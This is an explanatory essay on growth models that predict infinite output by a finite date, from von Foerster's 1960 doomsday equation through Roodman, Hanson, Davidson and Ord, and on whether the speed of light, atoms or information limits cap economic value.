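# Finite-time singularities in growth models and the physical limits on economic growth

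## Why some growth models reach infinity on a definite date

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. In 2019 it was about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, twice the figure for 2000. The earliest doublings probably took thousands of years each. Over the long run the percentage growth rate has risen, which makes the growth super-exponential. Economists usually treat growth as exponential, meaning that the rate stays constant and every doubling takes the same time. Some equations that fit the long record well give infinite output when extended forward to a particular date, only decades away, which is called a finite-time singularity.

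Nobody expects infinite output, and almost everyone agrees that growth must eventually stop because the Earth and its usable energy are finite. People disagree about whether growth could first become many times faster than it is today, and whether equations that predict infinite output are any evidence about that.

### The equation

Write Y for output and t for time. The simplest equation of this kind is

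dY/dt = kY^(1+B)

The left side is the speed at which output rises, k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by Y gives the percentage growth rate, kY^B. If B = 0, the rate is k at every size, and growth is exponential. If B is greater than 0, a larger economy grows at a higher percentage rate, and the solution is

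Y = (kB(t* − t))^(−1/B)

Here t* is a date that depends on the starting size. As t approaches t*, the bracket shrinks to zero and Y grows without bound, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. The growth rate at time t is 1/(B(t* − t)), which depends only on B and the time left until t*. An economy on this curve that now grows at rate g will therefore reach the singularity in 1/(Bg) years.

If B = 1 and the economy starts out growing at 1% a year, the singularity is 100 years away. The table compares this economy with one that grows at a steady 1%.

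| Year | Hyperbolic output (start = 1) | Hyperbolic growth rate | Output at a steady 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 1.6 |
| 75 | 4 | 4% | 2.1 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% | 2.4 |
| 96.7 | 30 | 30% | 2.6 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 2.7 |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 50 years, the second takes 25 and the third 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years. Growth looks ordinary for most of that century, and at year 50 it is only 2% a year. It passes 30% a year, the researcher Tom Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, only about three years before the end.

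Any positive B produces a singularity, but a smaller B delays it. With B = 0.1 and the same initial growth rate of 1%, the singularity takes a thousand years to arrive. In a model the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988, population and technology grow ever faster but never become infinite, because the growth rate rises with the logarithm of their size rather than with a power of it. Whether a model with accelerating growth reaches infinity therefore depends on the exact form of the feedback, which historical data can only partly settle.

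### Why growth might feed on itself

The economic case for a positive B is a feedback loop in which output pays for more people, capital (machines and buildings) and ideas, all of which raise output again. People and capital alone would not make growth accelerate, since an economy with twice the workers and twice the factories is roughly two copies of the old one. Ideas can make it accelerate because any number of people can use the same idea at once.

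In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman (2020) works through the loop with small numbers. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double everything. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input gains four units in the next generation and reaches 6. Output rises to 36, having grown by a factor of 4 in the first generation and 9 in the second. If technology stays at one unit, output goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is exponential growth.

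Textbook models avoid this acceleration by assumption. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, from which most of them descend, labour and technology grow at fixed rates that nothing in the model can change. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind the essay, instead lets every input respond to output. Steady growth then almost never occurs, and the modelled economy either decays or accelerates towards infinity. This acceleration can happen even if ideas get harder to find, because a bigger economy can spend more on finding them.

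For most of history, population growth was the strongest part of the loop. When farms produced more, they could support more people, and a larger population had more potential inventors. Living standards stayed near subsistence. In the last century or so, families stopped having more children as they grew richer. The world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–2020. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that better technology raised the demand for skills, and parents responded by having fewer children and investing more in each. Extra output still pays for machines and laboratories, but it no longer increases the number of people available to work in them.

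In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander (2019) dates the break to the 1960s and suggests that AI might reverse it. If AI can do a researcher's work, money can buy more researchers, much as food once produced more of them by supporting a larger population. More generally, if machines can replace labour, the economy can use its output to build more labour, which restores the old feedback loop between the two. The argument requires AI to replace people across most of the work that matters. If some essential tasks still require humans, the number of humans will continue to limit growth.

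### The doomsday equation of 1960

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, all at the University of Illinois, were the first to set out the paradox clearly. Their paper on population, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", appeared in *Science* in November 1960. Von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

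Their reasoning began with fruit flies in a milk bottle. The flies compete, so their growth slows as the bottle fills. Humans can talk to each other and form coalitions against nature, and a larger coalition may be a more effective one, in which case growth would speed up with numbers. To test this the three authors took 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve:

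population = 179 billion / (years left until doomsday)^0.99

In the notation above, B is 1/0.99, or almost 1, so their equation is nearly the same as the worked example in the table. Their curve typically differed from the data by about 7%. They calculated that Napoleon, with the figures available at the time, could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years. They also assumed that technology would go on feeding everyone, as it always had, so they wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death."

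The fit put the singularity at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed to that margin and explained the exact day as a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. *Science*'s October 2026 news report, quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), adds that von Foerster had looked for a suitable date near the middle of the range and found a Friday the thirteenth.

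It is less clear how much else was a joke. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that von Foerster, a trained magician, never quite said. He appeared serious when he defended the article in print, and he never wrote about human population again. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing it with him and says that he meant it tongue in cheek, but to make the point that people should limit population growth deliberately and not wait for the planet to do it. The doomsday article supports this reading, since it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control on the birth rate that would keep the population constant.

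The forecast annoyed demographers. One objection was that a population can hardly double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, which is correct but rules out only the last stretch of the curve. Harold Dorn, a public health expert, wrongly predicted in 1962 that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation gave fairly accurate figures until around 1993, and in 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

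The formula failed because it required the growth rate of world population to keep rising. The rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the formula, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The predicted total for 2020 was over 25 billion. On the predicted date, the world held around 8.3 billion people, according to United Nations data cited by DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The prediction's error margin extends to 2032, but the curve is already too high by tens of billions for the extra time to make it correct.

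Cohen argues that the equation failed because von Foerster left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. The economist Javier Birchenall, in a commentary that *Science* published for the anniversary, calls the episode "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Rocha objects that von Foerster would have agreed, since his larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts. The equation matched two thousand years of estimates and then about thirty years of new data, but it failed when the behaviour that had produced the pattern changed. No one could have predicted from the historical fit when that would happen.

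### Roodman's fit to world output

Population stopped following the hyperbola, but output per person was rising quickly, so total output might have stayed closer to it. Roodman tested this on a GWP series from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion.

The early numbers are rough. In one standard database, the uncertainty in the population estimates is ±100% for 10,000 BCE and still ±25% for 1700. To test how much this mattered, Roodman shifted the whole series up and then down, with the largest shifts in the oldest figures, and the date of the singularity moved by only three or four years. It seems a more serious weakness that the older part of the series is close to a population series multiplied by a constant, because most people lived near subsistence until about 1800. Much of the evidence for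 acceleration therefore comes from the period when more output still meant more people.

Von Foerster's smooth curve did not capture the irregularity of history. Roodman added a random element, using mathematics that economists had developed to price financial options. The modelled economy receives a small random shock at every moment, and each shock affects later growth because a smaller economy grows more slowly and a larger one faster. A plague, for example, can delay all the growth that follows. Running the model many times from 10,000 BCE produces a range of alternative histories, one of which explodes by 3000 BCE while others still have not by 5000 CE. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these runs.

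The best estimate of B was 0.55. When the model starts from gross world product in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of ±16 years. The chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the infinity merely possible.

The ±16 years measures how precisely the data fix the median date if the model has the right form. It does not allow for the form being wrong, and neither does the 1 in 10^69. In the fitted model, an economy eventually either explodes or decays towards nothing, so output cannot level off or settle into steady growth. The 1 in 10^69 is therefore the chance that a run of bad luck shrinks today's economy so far that it never recovers, and does not measure how likely a plateau is.

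Other choices of data give different dates. Extending the series back a million years gives 2060 if the figures after 1950 are annual and 2041 if there is one per decade. Fitting the same model to population alone gives 2175, presumably because the fall in fertility counteracts the earlier trend.

Roodman also tested how well the model predicts growth. For each of 14 dates, he fitted it only to earlier data and compared its prediction for the next observation with the actual value. If the model were right, the actual values would be spread evenly across the percentiles of its predictions, in no particular order. Instead, the values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 all lie above the 90th percentile, so growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the earlier record implied. The four values since 1990 are all low. Independent shocks would rarely produce runs like these, which suggests that the model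 is missing something systematic. The recent run is directly relevant to the forecast.

By a rough calculation, a curve with B = 0.55 and a singularity in 2047 implies a growth rate in 2019 of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. GWP actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of less than 4% a year. The model arrives at 2047 because it starts from the size of the economy in 2019 and uses the growth rate that the long trend implies for an economy of that size. With the actual growth rate and the same B, the formula puts the singularity in the late 2060s.

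## What the infinity is taken to mean

Infinite output is impossible whether the model puts the singularity in 2047 or the late 2060s. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is not sure that anyone who works on models of runaway AI progress expects a literal infinity. Some people think the impossible endpoint discredits the whole model. Others trust the model up to a point but think the infinity shows that it is missing something.

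### The infinity as a refutation

Roodman quotes a quip by Solow, whose own model keeps growth steady by assumption. Solow said that claiming a quantity will eventually pass any bound is quite different from claiming that "it will exceed any stated bound before Christmas."

As Roodman concedes, steady growth of 3% a year also leads to absurd quantities if it runs for long enough, so an impossible far future is not enough reason to reject hyperbolic growth. A better objection is that the predicted date is so near. If a model must fail within decades, whatever makes it fail may already be affecting the economy, and the slow growth since 1990 is at least consistent with that.

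*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a think-tank essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, instead criticises the assumptions that produce the infinity. It responds to two reports, Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) and Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), which both argue that AI could restore the old feedback loop between output and labour. In the simplest such model, output is proportional to K^α, where K is capital, including the machines that have replaced workers. Growth fades if α is slightly below 1, because each addition to capital yields less than the one before, but accelerates towards infinity if α is slightly above 1. The essay calls the forecasts of explosive growth a trivial consequence of this "knife edge".

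Davidson had already used the same fact to argue the opposite. He points out that in most models that try to explain growth, steady exponential growth requires some number to have one exact value. If the number is slightly higher, output heads for infinity, and if it is slightly lower, growth dies away. The economist Jakub Growiec has proved that a wide class of models shares this property. Davidson seems to be right about this, since accelerating growth needs only a value above the threshold, while the steady growth that economists usually assume needs that exact value.

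The essay is more persuasive on whether a real economy would be above the threshold. By its account, Erdil and Besiroglu add the effect of research to the effect of capital. They take the return on research effort to be 0.32, an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Growth accelerates if α and this return add up to more than 1, so α has to be above 0.68. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that 0.32 would hold, because Bloom's team estimated it in an economy with human researchers. Without a major breakthrough, the return might fall towards zero as AI researchers multiplied.

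The essay also expresses doubt that increasing returns in one industry add up to increasing returns for a whole economy. A pizzeria may become more productive as it grows, but eventually its customers have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help make hamburgers. Davidson had examined a related model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new firms keep appearing and spread research more thinly, at exactly the pace that keeps growth steady. The model made him slightly more confident in steady growth, but he found two of its implications hard to believe. The number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, and a law against new firms would send output to infinity.

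The two sides disagree less than the argument about knife edges suggests. According to the essay, AI will probably speed growth up, perhaps dramatically, until the economy settles at a higher level, but growth probably couldn't stay at 30% a year.

### The infinity as a sign of something missing

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves to two thousand years of population and output estimates and to long records of stock prices. They found a singularity at 2052 ± 10 for both population and the economy. They regard singularities as "mathematical idealisations" that never occur in reality but signal an abrupt change of regime, like the phase transition when water boils.

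The predicted date depends heavily on the curve. A simple power law gave 2078 for population and 2068 for the Dow Jones index, so the two physicists tried to narrow the range with more flexible curves that oscillate around the trend. They also suggest that the change has already begun. Population growth peaked around 1970, some 80 years before their singularity, which they explain by saying that real transitions are less sharp than ideal ones. This makes their account hard to test, because it can treat a slowdown as the start of the new regime and further acceleration as the last phase of the old one.

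Roodman quotes Johansen and Sornette with approval and suggests two things his own model might have left out, the first of which is time. His equations treat innovation as a smooth flow of infinitely many tiny steps, each of which spreads around the globe instantly, but real inventions take time to spread. An economy that advances in steps of finite length can become enormous, but it cannot reach infinity by a fixed date.

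The other omission is natural resources. Roodman simulated an economy in ten-minute steps, starting in the Stone Age with many people and little technology. Population fell at first, the economy stayed almost still for centuries, and then output exploded. He next added a stock of natural resources, which economic activity depletes and sunlight slowly replenishes. The extra resources brought the explosion forward by a thousand years. The economy then consumed them much faster than they could recover, and both resources and output collapsed.

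The simulated collapse is not a forecast, because the simulation fixes how much damage each unit of output does, and nobody in it can switch to cleaner energy or conserve what is left. The simulation is useful as a counterexample because it has the same accelerating growth as the simpler original model but no permanent climb to infinity. The infinity in the original model is therefore not a good reason to reject every model with accelerating growth. Roodman concludes that the human economy is unstable and might spike, plunge or do some of each.

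Davidson similarly argues, in more general terms, that scientific theories often work well within some range and fail outside it. We should also expect growth models to fail outside their range because the cycle of output, capital and technology must weaken once people are using the available resources as well as possible. That explains why output will never be infinite, but it gives little reason to think the economy has already reached its limits.

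He adds that some models predict explosive growth without infinite output. In one, studied by William Nordhaus and by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, machines do all the work of producing goods, while technology improves at a pace set outside the model. Output is then AK, where K is capital and A is output per unit of capital. If a fifth of output goes into new capital and 5% of the old capital wears out each year, capital grows at a yearly rate of 0.2A − 0.05. That is 3% when A is 0.4 and 35% when A is 2. The growth rate rises as technology improves, but it is finite at every date because A is. The objection that infinite output is absurd therefore does not apply to models like this one.

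Davidson gives more weight to the objection that Roodman's model predicts much faster growth than has actually occurred, with a median of 7% for 2020. He therefore built a variant in which growth in each period is correlated with growth in the period before, so that forecasts start from the actual rate of about 3%. The median year in which growth passes 30% moved from 2043 to 2082, and the 80% range widened from 2034–2065 to 2035–2870. The wider range seems more important than the later median, because it means that in this variant the historical data barely constrain how late explosive growth might come.

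Davidson attributes the gap to the fall in fertility, which he dates to around 1880 in rich countries, and thinks the long-run models might apply again with AI. This keeps the models consistent with recent growth, but the historical curve then cannot be used to predict a date, which would depend on when AI can replace most human labour.

The missing factor could stop growth before or after it becomes explosive, depending on how large the economy is when the factor takes effect. On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate rises as output to the power B. With Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B, the economy must become about 66 times larger (10^(1/0.55)) for growth to rise from 3% to 30% a year. A limit at 20 times today's output would prevent explosive growth on this curve, but a limit at a thousand times would be too late to prevent it. AI could raise the growth rate by another route, as in the model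 with fully automated production, and growth might then become explosive before the economy is 66 times larger.

### Acceleration in separate eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson explains the same long acceleration without a singularity. He describes history as a few eras, each with its own steady growth rate. A new way of producing things starts small and grows faster than the old economy around it, until it is large enough to determine the growth rate of the whole economy. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, while world output in 1750 was taking about a century to double.

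Hanson fitted this model to estimates of world output over two million years. The last row of the table assumes the next jump in speed will resemble an earlier one.

| Era | Doubling time of output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |
| Possible next era | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | no date |

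The actual doubling time was about 15 years when Hanson wrote. He attributed the difference to a slow transition to industry that was still under way. His curve missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for his best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hyperbola, because his curve has more adjustable parameters.

Growth in this model becomes infinite only if there are infinitely many eras, each faster than the last, which Hanson calls unreasonable to expect. Even one more era would be a dramatic change, since an economy that doubled every two weeks would double 26 times in a year and end it about 67 million times larger. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicts that within about a century the economy will change to one that doubles every month or faster.

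The evidence for this last era is thin. It consists of two earlier economic transitions and a comparison with the growth of animal brains before humans appeared. The same reasoning also gives poor estimates of timing. If the industrial era had brought as many doublings as farming or hunting did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had already passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000.

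In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson uses "singularity" to mean growth that is extremely fast but finite. To cause it, a technology would have to improve almost every kind of investment, including the worst one that anyone is willing to make. Almost free electricity generation would make only a minor difference at first, he argues, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. He finds it hard to see how any single technology could bring about such growth, but thinks the accumulation of all technologies might in about a century and a half.

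### How the length of the feedback loop rules out infinity

Ord studies AI capability in a loop where AI systems help build better AI systems. Researchers usually model this loop with the equation for hyperbolic growth, replacing output Y with capability A, so any acceleration leads to infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of equation, and that growth can accelerate forever without a singularity.

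His first example is

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate here is log A, which rises without limit with A, so growth is super-exponential. Lee's population model has the same form of feedback. If A starts at 2, it squares itself every 0.69 units of time, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Each doubling is quicker than the last, but the doubling times shrink only roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series has no limit, so infinitely many doublings take infinite time. In the hyperbolic example with B = 1, the doubling times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 2.

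Such an equation could arise if AI systems did the research and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their total number, because they learned only a little from each other. Ord admits this is a narrow case. Raising log A to any power above 1 brings the singularity back.

His stronger argument is about what he calls the generation time, the time the feedback loop takes to complete one cycle. In an equation like dA/dt = A², every improvement starts producing further improvements instantly. In practice, someone has to design, build and test the next system before it can contribute. Suppose this takes a year, and each year A increases by A². The table compares this yearly version with the continuous one.

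| Time in years | Continuous feedback | One loop a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 2 |
| 2 | – | 6 |
| 3 | – | 42 |
| 4 | – | 1,806 |

The yearly version passes three million in year 5 but never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of loops fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for any formula with a fixed generation time, however fast the growth, and for any loop with a minimum duration.

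A singularity is possible only if the loops keep getting shorter. Under Ord's theorem, they must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, and their total gains must have no upper limit. The second condition is easy to meet, since a gain of 1 per loop is enough. The first is demanding, because loops can keep getting shorter without meeting it. Loops that last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on all fit into one year, but loops that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not fit into any finite period.

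Ord illustrates the first condition with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, the researchers who design computers are programs that run on them, so each doubling of computer speed halves the time needed for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and infinitely many are complete within four years. Ord thinks real improvement loops would stop getting shorter well before that. An AI system can revise the software around it in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of the overall system and would soon run out of improvements to make.

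Some quantities can become infinite without anything impossible happening. One example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. If a system improves until it stops making mistakes, this measure becomes infinite, but that only means the system completes 100% of certain tasks correctly. Infinite GWP, by contrast, would be physically impossible, at least if producing goods and services always takes some matter and energy.

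Ord combines these points into a plausible course for an AI boom. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the loops get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. When the loops can shrink no further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, provided that each loop still improves capability by a fixed percentage. Finally, the improvements run out and capability levels off.

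The arithmetic also applies to economic output, since factories, skills and inventions all take time to produce more of themselves. It gives Roodman's remark about time lags a firm basis. It also limits what historical data can establish, because whether a curve ever reaches infinity depends on feedback at sizes the economy has not yet reached. Ord gives the example of a monthly growth rate that rises from 10% to 20% to 30%. If the rate keeps rising by the same amount each month, there is no singularity, though many would take those three figures for the start of a hyperbola.

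The rest of Ord's account applies less directly to economic growth. Greater AI capability raises output only as fast as people can put it to use, and the feedback loops in a physical economy include construction and mining, which may be much slower than software. A minimum generation time still allows very fast growth. If automated factories could build copies of themselves in a year, with enough materials and energy, their output could double annually, which is more than three times the growth rate that Davidson calls explosive.

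## Whether matter and the speed of light cap economic value

Steady growth would take thousands of years, not decades, to produce absurd quantities. In *Limits To Growth*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson supposed that the world economy kept doubling every 15 years for another 10,000 years. That is about 667 doublings, which would multiply output by 10^200. Our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms and holds most of the mass within a million light years, so each atom would have to support 10^130 economies the size of today's. With ten billion people in each economy, that is 10^140 people per atom at today's standard of living, or one person per atom with a standard of living 10^140 times higher.

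Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), repeated the calculation with slower growth. Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, assumed 2% a year for 8,200 years:

growth in output = 1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

atoms in the galaxy = (4.5 × 10^12 solar masses × 2 × 10^30 kg) / (1.67 × 10^−27 kg per atom) ≈ 5 × 10^69

Each atom would have to support an economy several times the size of today's world economy. The estimated number of atoms is too high, because it treats the galaxy's whole mass as hydrogen, the lightest element, when most of that mass is dark matter. The calculation also assumes that the economy could use the entire galaxy, most of which is too far away to reach in 8,200 years.

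At 2% a year, output grows tenfold every 116 years, so an error of a factor of a million in the count would move the date by only about 700 years. The growth rate matters much more. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) points out that with Hanson's 15-year doublings, each atom would have to support one person's share of the economy after only 3,000 years.

### How the speed of light limits resources

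Suppose a civilisation expands in every direction at the speed of light, c. After t years it fills a sphere of radius ct. If space contains matter at an average density ρ, the amount within reach is

R = (4/3)πρc³t³

R rises by 4πρc³t² a year. Dividing this by R gives a percentage growth rate of 3/t. Resources can therefore grow by at most 2% a year after 150 years of expansion, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000. Because this limit keeps falling, resources cannot grow exponentially forever.

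Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, derive the same limit by starting from a constant growth rate. If the volume grows at a constant rate r, the radius grows at r/3, so the edge of a sphere of radius X moves outwards at rX/3. The edge's speed reaches the speed of light, c, when X = 3c/r. That is 150 light years for growth of 2% a year and 10 light years for growth of 30%.

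Other writers call this boundary the light cage, a term from a 2002 paper by McInnes. He assumed 1% growth from a sphere the size of the Earth, and *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) reports that he put the limit at a radius of 300 light years, reached after 8,000 years. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, used similar rates of population growth but expected the limit between the years 2900 and 3400. Their limit comes much sooner because they let people settle only on Earthlike planets, which are far apart, while McInnes let them fill the whole sphere.

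McInnes thought that a civilisation at this boundary would either collapse or deliberately stop growing, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014). Under the formula, the civilisation could instead keep expanding while its growth rate falls as 3/t.

In a 1996 mailing-list post, *Re: accept no limits*, the researcher Anders Sandberg wrote that growth of anything must eventually slow to t³ or less, unless someone finds a way to travel faster than light or to store unlimited information in a finite space. Even t³ growth cannot last forever, because the universe's expansion is accelerating. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) estimates that everything more than about 14.5 billion light years away is permanently out of reach.

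The 3/t limit applies only once a civilisation is using everything it can reach. Today's economy uses a tiny fraction of one planet's matter, so its use of resources could grow much faster than that for a long time. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the speed of light and similar limits must eventually stop growth, but they think these are very unlikely to block explosive growth from AI this century.

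### Whether value needs matter

Output can grow because the economy uses more resources or gets more value from each unit. The speed of light limits only resource use. For output to keep growing exponentially under this limit, value per atom would have to grow exponentially too.

Hanson's post was partly a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote on Econlib (2009), "Economics is about value, not matter." Caplan expected working virtual reality within a century and asked why growth of 1% or even 10% a year could not then continue forever inside simulations. He thought computing power might be scarce, but that few people would care whether a simulated world was accurate down to the microscopic level. Several of his readers replied that computers are physical too, so matter limits how many simulations can run and how detailed they can be. This limit leaves open whether the experiences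 inside them could keep improving.

Hanson doubted that any experience could be good enough. He imagined someone at subsistence level whose wellbeing rises with the square root of income. This person can either have today's average income, 20 times subsistence, for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive 10^140 times subsistence only if every die shows a 1. The person should roll the dice, because a 1 in 10^69 chance of 10^70 (the square root of 10^140) is worth 10, while the certain income is worth about 4.5. Hanson thought that creatures like us would not accept such odds for anything virtual reality could offer.

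His result depends heavily on the square root. Economists often assume instead that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling adds the same amount. On this assumption, an income of 10^140 times subsistence is only about a hundred times as big an improvement as the move from subsistence to today's average, so the same person would need a chance of almost 1% before giving up the certain income. A very good virtual world might conceivably provide an improvement that large.

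Caplan answered with a universe containing one person and one excellent virtual reality machine, where whatever the person thinks of happens. He asked why we should not call this person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson replied that the person would surely not give up half of a normal income for an arbitrarily small chance of playing god. This reply is a good reason to deny that the experience has infinite value, but it does not show how large a finite value could be. In a later post on Econlib, Caplan accepted Hanson's view that population growth must eventually drive incomes down to subsistence, but only for flesh-and-blood lives, not for vivid simulations. He added that "It has to stop sometime" was just as true when the human population was 10,000.

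Karnofsky's readers raised the same objection, and he replied in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He grants that people might one day discover an experience worth 10^71 times the world's current annual output. A 1 in 10^71 chance of having it would then be worth a full year of that output. If every atom in the galaxy were a person who took that chance, probably none of them would get the experience.

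He also imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth a year of world output, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to become about 20 billion times better.

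Karnofsky admits that this does not prove 2% growth impossible. He argues more persuasively that to create so much value, people would probably have to discover what makes experiences valuable and how to arrange matter to produce the most value. With that knowledge, he expects, they would approach the limit quickly rather than through thousands of years of 2% growth. This argument works even if nobody knows where the limit is.

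### Counting bits instead of atoms

An economy of simulations would need to store and process information, so the number of atoms may be the wrong limit to use. In a 2009 post on his blog Unenumerated, Nick Szabo suggested storing information in particles of light. He estimated that the Sun's protons and neutrons, if converted into light, could hold about 10^97 bits, while the solar system has only about 10^57 atoms. Nobody knows how to do this. Even if it worked, the extra factor of 10^40 would allow only about 4,700 more years of growth at 2% a year. Szabo agreed that exponential growth in the use of materials must end.

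Physics also limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can contain. Sandberg and Manheim use this limit, called the Bekenstein bound, to calculate a cap of 2.5 × 10^106 bits for the Milky Way. If value rose in proportion to the number of bits, and today's economy needed only one bit, growth of 2% a year would reach the cap in about 12,400 years.

Value might instead depend on how the bits are arranged. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible arrangements, so the galaxy's bits could be arranged in about 2^(10^106) ways. At 2% a year, output would need more than 10^107 years to grow by that factor. Sandberg and Manheim argue that value must still be finite, because a finite set of arrangements must include a best one. But a commenter on Overcoming Bias observed that a cap on the number of distinguishable states "does not place any limit on their value". No known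 law of physics determines whether the best possible arrangement would be ten times better than today's world or 10^200 times better.

Sandberg and Manheim also estimate economic value under generous assumptions. They suppose that the galaxy's entire mass is turned into 4 × 10^40 people who work for 100,000 years. If each person produces a million dollars' worth of value a year, the total amounts to an annual return of 0.08% on everything humanity could invest today. If each produces 10^100 dollars' worth, the return is still only 0.3%, so even that output could not sustain 2% a year for that long. However, the calculation assumes that each person's output stays fixed, while Caplan claimed that it could keep rising.

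### What gross world product measures

The ratio of GWP to the matter the economy uses is not fixed. Statisticians cannot add haircuts to tonnes of steel, so they weight each product by its price. Annual real growth is roughly the average growth in the quality-adjusted quantities people buy, weighted by spending. Suppose people spend half their income on virtual worlds, and statisticians judge this year's worlds to be 4% better than last year's. Output then rises by 2%, even if nothing else changes and the economy uses no extra atoms.

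Growth of 2% a year for 8,200 years multiplies the index by 3 × 10^70. But each step compares only neighbouring years, and nobody has to choose between the first year and the last, so this figure need not mean that anyone has 3 × 10^70 times as much of anything. The index can also understate material gains. If machines made most goods almost free, those goods would have almost no weight in later growth, however many people had them.

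Measured GWP could therefore pass 10^70 times today's level without breaking a physical law, much as Ord's measure of reliability can become infinite. Karnofsky avoids this problem by defining 2% growth as 2% more of whatever is really valuable about the world's output. This makes his claim clearer, but the claim is no longer strictly about GWP as statisticians measure it.

How much this weakens the conclusion depends on what is growing. Population, buildings, machines and computer memory all need matter or energy, so none of them can grow exponentially forever. But value per person has no known physical limit low enough to support the argument. The case against thousands more years of 2% growth in value is that the results would be extraordinary and the trend is only a couple of centuries old. These seem to be good reasons not to expect such growth, but not proof that it is impossible.

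### What Karnofsky infers from the limit

Karnofsky's main conclusion does not require a proof. Growth of a few percent a year feels normal because it began before anyone now alive was born. But it has lasted only a couple of centuries, and on his figures it can continue for at most about 82 more centuries. He therefore regards steady growth as an anomaly and thinks people should pay more attention to three alternatives. Growth could slow until the economy stagnates, it could accelerate explosively until it reaches the limits, or a catastrophe could cause a collapse after which civilisation never regains today's growth.

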